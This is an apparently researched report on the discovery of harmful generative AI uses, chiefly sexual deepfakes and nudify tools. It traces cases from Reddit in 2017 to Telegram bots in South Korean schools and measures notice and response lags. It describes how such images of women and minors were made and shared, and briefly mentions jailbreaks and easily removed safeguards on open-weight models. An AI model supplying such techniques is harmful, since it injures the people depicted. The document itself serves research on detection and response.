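# Who discovers the harmful uses of new generative AI tools first, and where

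## What does it mean to discover a harmful use first?

Generative AI tools create text, images, sound or video on request. People mostly use them for work, study and amusement, but some use them to harm others, for instance by faking a nude picture of a classmate or cloning a relative's voice for a fraud. The *originator* of a harmful use is the person or group that first uses a tool in that way. The *first noticer* is the person or body that first recognises the use as harmful and tells others. The first noticer may be a victim, a journalist, a researcher, a hotline or the tool's developer.

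On 23 June 2019 a website began to offer DeepNude, a program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. *Automating Image Abuse* (Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli, 2020) reports that the site drew over 500,000 visitors and 95,000 downloads before its owners took it offline on 28 June. Thirteen days later, an operator the paper does not name launched a bot, an automated account, on the messaging app Telegram. The bot did much the same thing, probably with an open-source version of the DeepNude software, and it worked on a phone. By the end of July 2020 its users had posted 104,852 of the images in two public channels.

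Sensity, a company that tracks deepfakes, is the first known to have noticed that a bot was being used to "undress" women and girls in pictures. All three people who wrote the report on the bot worked there. Fox News quotes Sensity's statement that it had uncovered the bot "early this year", meaning 2020, and the company made its discovery public on 20 October. The women in the pictures did not raise the alarm. MIT Technology Review's *A deepfake bot is being used to “undress” underage girls* (2020) reports that most of them probably had no idea, and that the researchers tried to contact the few they could identify, but none answered.

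### Four events and two lags

Discovering a harmful use involves four events, so there is no single answer to who discovered it. The *first harmful use* occurs when someone uses the tool against a real target. *Spread* begins when other people learn of the use and copy it. The *first report* occurs when someone who has recognised the harm tells the public or a body that could act. The *first effective response* occurs when the developer, a platform or the authorities introduce a change that makes the use harder or rarer, rather than just promising to investigate.

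The *notice lag* is the time from the first known harmful use to the first report. The *response lag* is the time from that report to the first effective response. An example with an invented voice-cloning app shows how to calculate both.

| Date | What happens | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2026 | A company gives the app to 200 testers | |
| 2 March | The app goes on general sale | |
| 4 March | A man clones a former colleague's voice and posts a humiliating recording on a forum | First harmful use |
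| 9 March | Other forum members do the same to people they know | Spread |
| 13 April | A victim tells a newspaper, which publishes her account | First report |
| 15 April | The company promises to look into the matter | |
| 3 May | The company starts to demand proof of the speaker's consent | First effective response |

The notice lag is 40 days and the response lag is 20. The promise of 15 April doesn't end either lag. If somebody searches the forum's archive in September and finds a similar recording that one of the testers posted on 20 February, the notice lag grows to 52 days, but only because people now know about an earlier recording.

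The notice lag is harder to measure in real cases. Sensity published 467 days after the Telegram bot launched, but that figure is only approximate. The launch date is used in place of the date of first use, which nobody recorded, and Sensity had told Telegram, the Russian social network VK and the police at some point before it published.

The response lag is even harder to determine. Telegram did not answer Sensity. Input's *Telegram still hasn't taken action against that deepfake nude bot* reports that Apple blocked the bot on its phones and the operator wiped a public gallery, but the bot still worked on Android and through Telegram's Mac app. An update to Sensity's web post on the findings, *Automating Image Abuse* (2020), mentions an investigation by the Italian data protection authority. In 2024, Wired still counted at least 50 Telegram bots of this kind with more than four million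 monthly users, according to Xataka On's *Telegram’s Other Big Problem Has Nothing to Do With Russia* (2024). A later analysis of 2.8 million messages in Italian and Spanish Telegram groups, which The Decoder describes, found such bots among the most sought-after services. The response lag for the original bot arguably ended at some point after October 2020, but the lag for the use itself has not ended.

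The closest thing to a general measurement of notice lag comes from *incident databases*, public catalogues of AI harms that draw mostly on news coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled three of them, for a total of 9,001 incidents. Among incidents with both dates known, the median lag between the start of the harm and the date listed in the database was 117 days. The middle half of the lags ranged from 5 to 485 days, so the Telegram bot's was towards the slow end of an ordinary range. These figures are a rough guide at best, because they cover every kind of AI harm, including car crashes, and a database's date only approximates that of the first report. The records gave a start date for fewer than half of the incidents, and where they gave only a month or a year, the researchers used its first day, which lengthens some of the lags.

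### What counts as misuse

Plenty of harm involves a generative tool that nobody misused. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study of 191 cases from media reports, builds on an earlier definition and describes misuse as the "deliberate use of generative AI tools by individuals and organisations" to assist or carry out "actions that may cause downstream harm". It also counts attacks on the AI systems themselves. It excludes accidents, and harm with no discernible actor that stems from a tool's malfunctions or limits, such as a chatbot's invented facts or biased answers.

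The core of the definition is the deliberate use of a tool in a way that harms another person. The definition also excludes harm that users suffer through their own ordinary use. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice, for example, has run into an error, so there is no originator to look for.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) also separates malicious use from malfunctions, but its test is whether someone uses AI to cause harm intentionally. On the Telegram bot's channels, users rated one another's fake nudes, and the makers of popular ones earned tokens for premium features. A man who joined in for the ratings or tokens may never have meant to hurt the woman in the photograph. His act is still misuse under Marchal and colleagues' definition, because he used the tool deliberately and the act could plainly harm her. That definition is more practical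 for case histories, since outsiders can often establish what people did with a tool but seldom what they intended.

A researcher who defeats a model's protections to publish the flaw counts as a misuser under the second half of the definition, because they have attacked an AI system. If nobody is harmed, it makes more sense to treat that researcher as the first noticer of a danger that may not yet have an originator.

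### Hosted models, open-weight models and the means of control

Where a generative tool runs strongly affects how soon anyone can notice a misuse and whether anyone can stop it. The tool's *model* is the trained program at its core, and the model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, which determine its output. A *hosted model* runs on the developer's servers. Users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface, so the developer can log each request, refuse it or close the user's account. An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone can download. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) stresses that a user can run and alter such a model on a private computer, out of the developer's sight.

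Hosting helps only if the host wants to prevent abuse. The Telegram bot ran on external servers, not on its users' phones, so its operator could control how it was used, but that operator sold premium access to the service.

*Safeguards* are measures meant to keep a model from causing harm. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers of leading closed models often combine changes to training, classifiers that screen content, and enforcement of the rules of use. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse. A user of an open-weight model may not need a jailbreak, because the safeguards are relatively easy to remove, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes.

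Users can also add abilities to a model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training the finished model further on additional data. Hawkins and colleagues give the harmless example of a user who trains an image model on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock. A popular technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, takes less computation because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of extra numbers. Users can share these numbers as a separate file and combine them with the base model. Such an add-on can adapt a model to a style of painting or to the face and body of one real person. Anyone who downloads the file can use it without doing the training themselves.

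A *nudify tool* is an app, website or bot that lets people with no technical skill use these techniques to turn an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude, often for paid credits. The result is one kind of *sexual deepfake*, an AI-made or AI-altered sexual image or video of a real person who has not consented to it.

Developers have two main ways to learn of misuse early. *Staged release* means giving a tool to small or selected groups before everyone else, so that problems surface while few people can cause them. *Deployment monitoring* means watching how people use a released tool, through logs, complaints and outside sources, to find and stop misuse. The developer of a hosted model can combine the two by monitoring each group of users and withdrawing access if necessary. With open weights, a staged release has to reveal problems before the weights are available for download. After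 that, the developer has no usage logs and has to look for signs of misuse in the *venues* where it appears or spreads, such as forums, group chats and public reply threads.

### Why the order matters

When only a hundred people know of a harmful use, a developer can close their accounts or a moderator can shut their forum, and there are few copies to remove. Once a million people have copied it, the same measures have to reach many platforms and private computers. DeepNude shows how quickly a harmful use can become hard to contain. The whole episode lasted five days, and its creators withdrew the program within 24 hours of a critical article in Vice, but people had already downloaded it 95,000 times. In July the creators sold the licence to an anonymous buyer for $30,000, and other people reverse-engineered the program and put improved versions online.

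The Telegram figures allow a rough estimate of the harm caused by delay. Ajder and colleagues report that the number of publicly posted images grew by 198% in the three months to the end of July 2020, from about 35,000 to about 105,000. Two thirds of the images therefore appeared in that quarter, and the total grew by about 44% a month. Membership of the bot's main channel rose by only about 14% over the same period, from 39,900 to 45,615, which suggests that most of the growth came from heavier use rather than new members. Sensity seems to have known of the bot by then. It is doubtful that an earlier public warning would have helped, given Telegram's silence, but each week of delay reduced the number of women it could have protected.

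Harmful uses are harder to stop when the tool is a downloadable file, because removing the file from a website doesn't remove the copies people already have. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable model variants for making images of identifiable people, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022.

Someone who notices a harmful use and goes straight to the press may speed up its spread. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the forums where people share nudify resources, cites evidence that activity on technical forums jumped after media coverage of tools such as DeepNude. Sensity tried to limit that risk by withholding details that would identify the bot and by informing the platforms and the police before it published.

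### The earliest known case is the earliest recorded one

A claim that a person or group discovered a harmful use first can only mean first among the cases that somebody noticed and recorded. Even in a well-documented case, the starting date is sometimes unclear. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), which draws on experience of running one of the main catalogues, describes incidents that last for years or merge into one another, so that an editor cannot say when the harm began. Disinformation campaigns are a typical example, because journalists tend to report them as one long operation and leave out the dates of individual acts.

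Estimates of scale also change. Soon after Sensity published its count of roughly 105,000 women, it said the true number might be more than 680,000, Rappler reported.

A harmful use that looks new may also be an old one that nobody had counted in the place where it occurred. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) gathered 24,105 sexual deepfakes from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan in early 2026. Private individuals made up 55.8% of the targets, against 4.7% in earlier studies. The researchers attribute the difference partly to a real shift and partly to the lower visibility of such victims. Much of the earlier research had looked at a site that allowed only celebrity targets. Yet in a poll of users of the Telegram bot, which opened in July 2019, 70% of respondents had said they were mainly after private individuals.

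A notice lag can therefore change as evidence turns up. Finding an earlier use makes the lag longer, while finding an earlier report, such as a victim's complaint that a platform never answered, makes it shorter and may change who counts as the first noticer.

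## Who made the first sexual deepfakes, and who exposed them?

The first known sexual deepfakes were videos that an anonymous programmer posted on Reddit towards the end of 2017. He called himself "deepfakes", which became the name of the technique. People had been faking sexual pictures of real women for much longer, and *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) traces the practice from darkroom composites to Photoshop. According to The Daily Dot, Reddit already had a forum, r/CelebFakes, whose members put stars' faces on the bodies of adult models. The programmer did the same for video, using machine learning. He was not an expert in the field, and he told an interviewer that he had "just found a clever way to do face-swap". DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* reports that he developed his algorithm with open-source software.

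The interviewer worked for Motherboard, Vice's technology outlet. *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked* (Cole, 2017), published on 11 December, described a fake video of the actress Gal Gadot. Samantha Cole later recalled, in VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created as a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, that she and her editors had tracked the man down by December. KQED credits her with the first report and calls him the first person known to have made such videos. The notice lag was probably a few weeks at most, but these accounts don't give the day of his first post, so a more exact figure isn't possible.

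### Two months on Reddit

A forum named after him, r/deepfakes, became the centre of the new hobby. For *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (2023), Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues recovered 1,256 of its discussion threads from an archive. The oldest date from 14 December 2017, three days after Cole's article, though the forum may have opened earlier because the archive has gaps. Its busiest month was January 2018, after the press had exposed the practice. The Next Web's *Someone is finally purging the AI-made fake celebrity porn from Reddit* (2018) also describes the trend as accelerating after Motherboard's report. The publicity may not have caused the growth, since better software arrived in the same weeks.

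The software was FakeApp, a desktop program that let people without programming skills make face-swapped videos. DW reports that another Reddit user posted it in early January, while Cole recalls that forum members had made it by the middle of the month. The Week's *AI-generated fake celebrity porn takes over Reddit* put the forum's membership at more than 15,000. Motherboard published a follow-up about FakeApp on 24 January, according to Journalism Design's *Deepfakes Chronologie*.

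The first videos showed film stars, but VICE's *The Toxic Online Culture of AI-Assisted Porn* reports that users went on to share fakes of their high school girlfriends and other private citizens. So makers began abusing people they knew personally within about two months of the first press report, and possibly sooner.

By 31 January 2018, the videos were being deleted from Reddit and Gfycat, a site that hosted short clips. On 7 February, 58 days after Cole's article, Reddit banned the forum and tightened its rules on involuntary pornography.

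### MrDeepFakes and DeepNude

Eight days after the ban, the first post appeared on the forum of a new website, MrDeepFakes. The site combined fake celebrity porn videos with a forum where members swapped advice, shared collections of face pictures and took commissions. The harmful use was already notorious, so only the site itself was left to discover, and it was not hidden. Timmerman and colleagues found that the web page of a popular open-source face-swapping tool linked to MrDeepFakes eight times as a place to get help. Of the 30 YouTube tutorials they sampled, 17 linked to that tool or to a sister project.

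The ban reduced visible activity at first. From January 2020 to August 2021, the MrDeepFakes forum averaged 724.5 posts a month, about 9.5% of the level on r/deepfakes in January 2018. This comparison covers only forum posts, not the videos themselves or any conversations that had moved to private channels.

In June 2019, while the forum was still small, the nudify program DeepNude was available for five days. It was far easier to use than face-swapping tools. Vice was again the first known to notice, publishing a critical article about four days after the launch.

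MrDeepFakes began to grow quickly only after 2021. In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) collected the site's public pages in late 2023 and counted 42,986 videos, uploaded by 1,880 users and viewed more than 1.5 billion times. Public requests for custom videos had more than tripled since 2021. Google searches for deepfakes rose over the same period, so the site's growth probably reflected wider interest in deepfakes rather than the continued arrival of users from Reddit.

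The site claimed to accept only celebrities, which for social media figures meant at least 100,000 followers on most platforms. Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often and found that 271 of them, or 14%, fell far below the site's thresholds. They found no online presence for 29. Two users had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters, most of whom had little or no following. The true share of obscure targets was probably higher, because the researchers didn't check the people who appeared least often.

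### Add-ons for real people

From late 2022, hobbyists could also use small add-on files that adapt an open-weight image model to one real person. They exchanged these files mainly on Civitai, a site that opened in November 2022. Hawkins and colleagues found that the first add-on tagged "Celebrity" appeared there the same month. The uploader's identity is unknown. The news site 404 Media noticed this use early. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite its 2023 article about new measures that Civitai introduced after a 404 Media investigation.

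Those measures did not stop the growth. By the end of 2024, Civitai hosted 34,439 add-ons and other model variants with the tag. A small group uploaded many of them. Of the 2,804 users who had uploaded at least one, about half had uploaded exactly one, while a single user had uploaded 975. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released an open-weight image model called Flux. By December, 44.3% of the new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted identifiable people. This is a useful precedent for a developer about to publish a model's weights, because the misuse became visible on a public website within months.

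The number of add-ons meant for sexual images is harder to determine. Only 77 were tagged "nude", but 4,998 were tagged "sexy", and uploaders had a reason to be discreet. Civitai prohibited suggestive portrayals of real people, but in practice the rule covered the sample pictures on its pages, not the add-ons themselves, so an uploader could comply by choosing innocent samples. Hugging Face, a larger and more general host of AI models, had a stricter policy that banned content published without the consent of the people in it. Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 models of identifiable people there, and concluded that Hugging Face probably acted mainly on complaints. Civitai did much better at blocking models for photorealistic depictions of children, as it had committed to do, and the researchers found none.

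In May 2025 Civitai removed its models of real people. *It Takes a Forum*, by Medeiros and colleagues, records a brief rise in mentions of add-ons and similar resources on 4chan in July and August, and suggests that sharing may have moved there. But the data begin on 9 June, so they cannot show how common these mentions were before the removal. A post from July gives more direct evidence. Its writer complained that since Civitai's ban "we had to make private new ones".

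Copies of the old files also survived. Cui and colleagues followed links that 4chan users had posted in early 2026 and found 1,451 models whose publishers described them as sexually explicit. Almost all the links led to one archive site, which the researchers don't name. Of the models they found there, 63% had disappeared at least once from the site that first hosted them, yet anyone could still download them.

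### The closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes shut down on 4 May 2025, according to Cui and colleagues, or on 5 May, according to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro. Its operators said that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service. On 28 April the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Wikipedia's *MrDeepFakes* also mentions an earlier joint investigation by several news organisations. Nobody has established whether either of these pressures led the provider to withdraw.

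The table sets out the lags for each step. Where nobody recorded the first harmful use, the notice lag starts from the tool's release.

| Step | Originator | First known noticer | Venue | Notice lag | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swapped videos, late 2017 | Reddit user "deepfakes" | Samantha Cole of Motherboard | Reddit | Probably a few weeks | 58 days, to Reddit's ban |
| FakeApp, January 2018 | Another Reddit user | Journalists, including Motherboard by 24 January | r/deepfakes | One to three weeks | About two weeks, to the same ban |
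| MrDeepFakes, February 2018 | The site's operators | None needed, as the use was already known | Its own website | None | Seven years and 11 weeks, from opening to closure |
| DeepNude, June 2019 | Its creators | Vice | Its own website | About four days | Within a day |
| Add-ons for real people, November 2022 | Unknown uploader | 404 Media, in 2023 | Civitai | At most 13 months | About one and a half to two and a half years, to Civitai's removal |

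Journalists quickly noticed whatever appeared publicly. The time it took to get a response varied far more, and depended mostly on who was in a position to act. DeepNude's creators gave in to bad publicity at once, and Reddit had a general audience and a reputation to protect. The operators of MrDeepFakes had no such reason to stop, so the site lasted until a supplier dropped it.

### Did the users move elsewhere?

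Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tried to measure how the House vote and the closure together affected the rest of the trade. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan's "Adult Requests" board and on two large pornographic sites, which they call Website A and Website B. They then estimated how many posts there would have been without the two events.

The researchers estimated the effect using a *synthetic control*. Y(t) is the number of posts in week *t* in Website A's section for sexual deepfakes, and X₁(t), X₂(t) and so on are the numbers in its other sections, which are for ordinary pornography. The researchers chose non-negative weights w₁, w₂, ... that add up to 1, so that the weighted sum w₁X₁(t) + w₂X₂(t) + ... followed Y(t) as closely as possible before 28 April 2025. After that date, this sum is the forecast, and the gap between Y(t) and the forecast is the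 estimated effect. To test whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if it had been the one affected, and compared the results with those for the deepfake section to see if it stood out.

Posting increased on all three sites. The 4chan board received on average 3,294 more posts a week than forecast, about a third of its usual volume. Website A received 737 more posts a week, about half of its usual volume, and 111 more newly active contributors. On Website B, the "AI-generated" category gained 103 posts a week, while the categories for fakes and for celebrities showed no significant change. The 4chan test compared only ten boards, so even ranking first gives a p-value of 0.10, which doesn't meet the usual standard of 0.05.

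The results are good evidence that activity on these sites did not fall, but much weaker evidence that the closure made it grow. Activity on Website A began rising in mid-March, weeks before the vote. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the law, or that a British deadline for online safety assessments may have played a part. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April, which disrupts the data for the weeks just before the cut-off.

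Ordinary pornography is also a poor guide to what would have happened to AI pornography in 2025. Wan, the open-weight video model behind two thirds of the fake videos that Cui and colleagues later found on 4chan, also appeared that year. A better tool would have raised activity in the AI sections but not in the others, which is the same pattern that displacement would produce. The researchers didn't follow individual users from one site to another. The Take It Down Act's requirement that platforms remove images on request took effect only in May 2026, so the study doesn't show whether that requirement works.

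After Reddit banned sexual deepfakes in 2018, the successor forum stayed far smaller for years. By 2025 several large venues were already open, and the files and knowledge had spread among them, which may be why losing one site made so little visible difference.

### Private targets

Cui and colleagues studied the same "Adult Requests" board for 41 days, from 27 January to 8 March 2026. They collected 80,366 posts and used automated detectors to identify 15,902 sexual deepfake images and 8,203 sexual deepfake videos. The 55.8% share of private individuals comes from another classifier, which was right on 88 of 100 test images. If all its errors ran in one direction, the true share could be as low as about 44% or as high as about 68%.

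Other evidence from the board suggests that most targets were private individuals. Of the 16,876 requests that the researchers identified, 74.8% concerned people who were not celebrities. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from an earlier period and judged that 86.1% asked for sexual deepfakes, apparently mostly of private individuals. Users often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates.

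The comparison with the past is less reliable. Cui and colleagues don't say where their figure of 4.7% for earlier studies comes from. Han and colleagues reported that 95.3% of the MrDeepFakes targets they examined were women, which leaves 4.7%. If the figure comes from there, it is the share of targets who were not women and doesn't measure fame. The 14% who fell below the site's own thresholds would be a better baseline, though still a rough one, because it is a share of people rather than of images and videos, and it uses a celebrity threshold of 100,000 followers where Cui and colleagues use 10,000.

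Medeiros and colleagues analysed 282,154 comments from a long-running series of threads on another 4chan board, from June to November 2025. They labelled 6,098 posts as requests for celebrities and only 190 as requests for private people, roughly the reverse of the pattern on "Adult Requests". They analysed only text, so they would have missed requests that identified a private person, such as a classmate, only by a photograph. Even so, the two boards seem to serve different purposes, and a change in the average target over the years could partly reflect which venues researchers studied.

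### Makers, teachers and sellers

A small number of people produce much of the material. On "Adult Requests", 61 users who posted under a name and supplied at least five items accounted for about a fifth of everything Cui and colleagues found. The most active posted 780. Requests peaked when that user opened a new thread. Some suppliers set conditions. One refused celebrities, and others wanted to know the woman's name and her relationship to the person asking. Several used their free work to advertise paid commissions on Discord or Telegram.

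Medeiros and colleagues focused more on how newcomers learn. They labelled 400 posts by hand, trained software to label the rest, and distinguished roles such as people who post images, people who request them and "educators", who share guides and answer technical questions. Educators wrote only 1.3% of the comments, but the study links them to 56.3% of the cases in which a user went from talking or asking to making images.

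That percentage represents 40 people. More than 95% of the comments on 4chan are anonymous, so the researchers could follow only 391 named users. Of these, 71 began in another role and later posted images, and 40 of them had dealt with an educator beforehand. The researchers don't report how many named users dealt with an educator and never posted an image. Without that number, it is impossible to tell whether the teaching led people to make images or whether people who had already decided to make them looked for a teacher.

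Reddit had banned r/deepfakes in 2018, but users of its other forums were now advertising nudify tools. Medeiros and colleagues collected 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums for AI pornography over the same months. Of these, 3,683 mentioned commercial nudify tools, 54 of which the researchers had identified beforehand. About two thirds of the users who mentioned a tool also posted a referral link, typically because the tool's makers rewarded them with credits for each new customer. One post about a Telegram bot attracted 380 further replies with such links. Most of these promoters posted only a few times, so banning the busiest accounts would remove little of the advertising. When the maker of the tool mentioned most often reserved the right to cancel users' credits in October 2025, mentions of it did fall sharply, although some users moved to rivals.

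### Do forums come before apps?

The face-swapping episode of 2017 and 2018 is the clearest case of a forum forming before there was an app. One hobbyist worked out a method, a forum formed around it, and about a month later a member packaged the method for beginners as FakeApp. Anyone reading r/deepfakes in January 2018 could have learned about FakeApp before most of the press did.

DeepNude doesn't fit this order. Its documented history begins with a finished product, which tinkerers took apart only afterwards.

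Hobbyist forums and commercial nudify tools now exist side by side, and the recent studies show little exchange between them. The fake-nude model that 4chan users mentioned most often came up 1,049 times there but only 18 times on the Reddit forums. On 4chan, 89.7% of reactions to a newly shared add-on were positive, whereas 30% of reactions to links for commercial nudify tools were negative. The makers of those tools may well build on models that hobbyists have refined, but neither Medeiros and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues traced a technique from a forum into a product. Doing so would require dating the technique's first appearance in both places. 4chan users also use finished products from elsewhere, and general-purpose models such as xAI's Grok account for a sizeable share of the models they mention.

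There is better evidence that the skill required has fallen steadily. Han and colleagues found that makers on MrDeepFakes faced three obstacles: getting enough pictures of the target's face, mastering the software, and having a powerful computer. FakeApp made the software easier to use. Add-ons reduced the pictures needed to about 20, which still made celebrities easier targets, but newer tools need only one, so anybody with a photograph online can be targeted. Commercial services removed the need for a powerful computer. A custom video on MrDeepFakes cost $87.50 on average across the 58 posts that named a price, while Cui and colleagues cite nudify services that charge as little as six cents an image. A still image is a simpler product than a video, but the price difference is large enough that a schoolchild could afford the nudify services.

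Most requests on the forums also go unmet, which leaves a lot of demand for such services. On "Adult Requests", 22.6% of requests received a matching image or video. Medeiros and colleagues found replies to only 0.4% of the image requests in the threads they studied, although their software probably missed some. Someone whose request goes unmet can learn the technique from an educator or pay for an app, and the app takes much less effort.

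## How did fake nudes reach schools, and who raised the alarm?

Schoolchildren were using nudify tools on their classmates by 2023. Two cases that autumn, in the Spanish town of Almendralejo and at Westfield High School in New Jersey, brought the practice to wide attention. In August 2024, reports of the same abuse at hundreds of schools caused a national crisis in South Korea. In Spain and New Jersey, girls found out before their schools or the police did. In Korea, some victims had been complaining for years before a newspaper investigation drew national attention to the abuse.

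### Almendralejo, September 2023

In August or September 2023, boys in Almendralejo, a town of just over 30,000 people, used at least two nudify tools on photographs from girls' social media profiles. They had reached the tools through links on Telegram, according to *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?* (Sánchez Benítez, 2025), an analysis of the court's judgment. They shared the results in two WhatsApp groups, and the images reached at least four of the town's five middle schools, Business Insider reports.

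The girls found out in different ways. Citi Newsroom (2023) reports that one came home from school and told her mother that fake topless photos of her were circulating and that the same had happened to others in her class. CNN's *Outcry in Spain as artificial intelligence used to create fake naked images* (2023) describes a girl who heard about her picture from a friend, and another who got hers from a boy who had demanded money from her. Williamson's *Mass distribution of AI-edited photos of underage girls* describes a family in which the son ran the chat where the pictures circulated and the 12-year-old daughter was among the victims.

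The parents of 28 girls formed a support group. The case became public when one of the mothers, Miriam Al Adib, a gynaecologist who was already prominent on social media, posted a video to reassure the girls and their parents. Even if the boys made their first image on 1 August, the notice lag was at most two months.

The police had identified at least 11 boys within days of the video. El Cronista reports that the police sent the prosecutor a 200-page file with about 20 complaints from families. On 20 June 2024, about nine months after the alarm, a juvenile court held 15 boys responsible for degrading treatment and distributing child pornography. The court counted 20 victims, aged 11 to 15. The judge gave the boys a year's probation, which included lessons on sex, equality and the responsible use of technology, and ordered their phones wiped before they were returned.

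Spain's data protection agency later fined one of the boys €2,000, reduced to €1,200 because he admitted responsibility and paid voluntarily. In November 2025, newspapers described the fine as the first of its kind in Europe, as the headlines in OECD's *Spain Fines Minors for AI-Generated Sexual Images of Adolescents* (2025) show. All these measures concerned the boys. In March 2024, Forbes' *Teen Boys Deepfaked Her Daughter. Then The School Made It Worse* (2024) still cited one of the services they had used as an example of a site that could produce such images within seconds.

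### Westfield High School, October 2023

The girls at Westfield had less evidence, because none of them saw the pictures. The fullest account of how the case began comes from a lawsuit that one girl's family brought against a boy and his parents. *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (Singer, 2024) summarises the family's allegations. They say that in the summer of 2023 the boy asked to follow the 15-year-old's private Instagram account, and she accepted. He then allegedly copied photos of her and several other girls, used an AI app to make sexual images of them, and shared these in a Snapchat group. It is unclear how he found the app.

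On 16 October, girls noticed that boys in their year were whispering and acting "weird", according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Fox News' *New Jersey student reportedly subject of AI-generated nude photos speaks out*. A few days later one of the boys told some of them what had happened. On 20 October the girls went to a vice principal. The notice lag was therefore one to four months, depending on when in the summer the boy made the first image.

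The members of the Snapchat group had known about the fake images all along. Four boys later admitted to a school counsellor that they had seen one of Francesca Mani, a 14-year-old who became the best known of the victims. If the boy who told the girls did so because he thought it was wrong, he may count as the first person to notice the harm; otherwise, the girls were the first.

The school responded the same day, but in ways that added to the harm. Mani's mother Dorota told Congress that staff called the girls to the office by name over the intercom but discreetly took the boys out of class. The principal emailed parents that the school believed the images had been deleted, although no employee had seen them. Snapchat messages delete themselves, so the school had little to check. *Officials* (Yané, 2023) reports that the school had confirmed seven victims by early November, and that Mani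 thought there might be more than 30.

Dorota Mani said that the school suspended one boy for a day or two. She also said she understood from the police that the school had interviewed the suspects in front of officers but without their parents, which made the suspects' statements unusable in court. The district says it immediately investigated and consulted the police. By the end of January 2024 the police had declined to bring charges. *Why Schools Need to Wake Up to the Threat of AI 'Deepfakes'* (Banerji, 2024) reports that the district added AI to its definition of cyberbullying in June and adopted a policy on the use of AI in October. If the June change counts as the first effective response, the response lag was about eight months. There is no evidence on whether the change made the abuse rarer.

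### South Korea before August 2024

Korean victims had reported sexual deepfakes to the police long before the problem drew national attention. In the summer of 2021 a university student whom CNN (2025) calls Ruma received fake nudes of herself, along with taunts that the police would never find the sender. The police told her that Telegram was notorious for withholding users' data. She and other victims turned to Won Eun-ji, an activist who had exposed an earlier sex crime ring. Won posed as a man in his thirties and spent nearly two years in the chat room before helping the police set a trap. In May 2024 the police arrested two former students of Seoul National University.

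A graduate of Inha University had a similar experience in late 2023, when strangers began asking whether she was the woman they had seen in a chat room. She went to the police and later entered the room herself to gather evidence, according to Asia Economy's *Another Deepfake Sex Crime Emerges on Campus, AI Threats Accelerate*. The room had reportedly existed since 2020 and had about 1,200 members.

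In July 2023 a pupil showed Kim, a high school teacher, Twitter screenshots of photos that somebody had secretly taken of her in class. Two days later, fake nudes of her appeared. Kim and a colleague feared that an official request for the Twitter user's identity would take too long, so they investigated on their own and identified a quiet student at the school.

### The chain of August 2024

Ko Narin, a reporter at the Hankyoreh newspaper, knew the police were investigating deepfake rings at two major universities and suspected there were more. She searched social media and found dozens of Telegram groups whose members uploaded photos of women they knew and had them turned into fake pornography. Some groups were for a single high school or middle school. One, for underage pupils at one school, had more than 2,000 members, she says in The Star's *Inside the deepfake porn crisis engulfing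 Korean schools* (2024). Her report appeared around 22 August.

The tool was easy to find. *With a click, 220,000+ member Telegram room generates illegal deepfake porn* describes how Hankyoreh reporters followed a link on X on 21 August to a Telegram bot that produced fake nudes for about 227,000 users. One post with such a link had appeared among X's trending posts. The bot gave new users two free images, then charged $0.49 for each additional one.

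Activists then took over from the newspaper in raising the alarm. BOOM's *South Korea's Deepfake Porn Crisis* (2024) reports that a feminist X user called Queen Archive, who had over 120,000 followers, received a tip about the Telegram rooms and published what she found. Victims wrote to her through the night. On 24 August an anonymous post on X announced another "Nth Room", a reference to the sex crime ring of 2019. The post had more than 18 million views by 4 September.

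Next, someone compiled a list of about 300 schools in a Telegram room for reporting cases, and several X accounts copied it over the weekend of 24 and 25 August, according to Daum's *Police investigate deepfake porn at schools nationwide*. By 26 August, one X account had listed 160 high schools, 61 middle schools and one elementary school. It included a school if chat room members had mentioned it when disclosing victims' personal details, according to Asia Economy's *Over 200 Middle and High Schools... Deepfake 'Gyeopjijinbang' Shock Spreads*. Student councils then warned their own schools. One told pupils that fakes of them were circulating on Telegram and that they should take down their photos, The Korea Times' *More Koreans fall victim to deepfake sex crimes* reports.

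On the same Monday, a boy put a map of the schools online. He was in his third year of middle school, according to Asia Economy's *A 3rd Year Middle School Boy Created a 'Deepfake Map' Alone*, but The Korea Times' *Deepfake map made by middle school student goes viral nationwide* (2024) calls him a middle school student in its headline and a high school freshman in its text. He had heard of about five victims at his school, one of whom he knew, and built the site in two hours. By 28 August it had received over three million visits and showed more than 500 schools, based on emails and social media posts he could not verify.

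On 28 August, six days after Ko's report, the police began a crackdown ordered by the president. On 2 September they announced a preliminary investigation into Telegram, their first ever. In late September parliament made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes, and raised the maximum sentence for making and distributing them from five years to seven.

### How reliable were the school lists?

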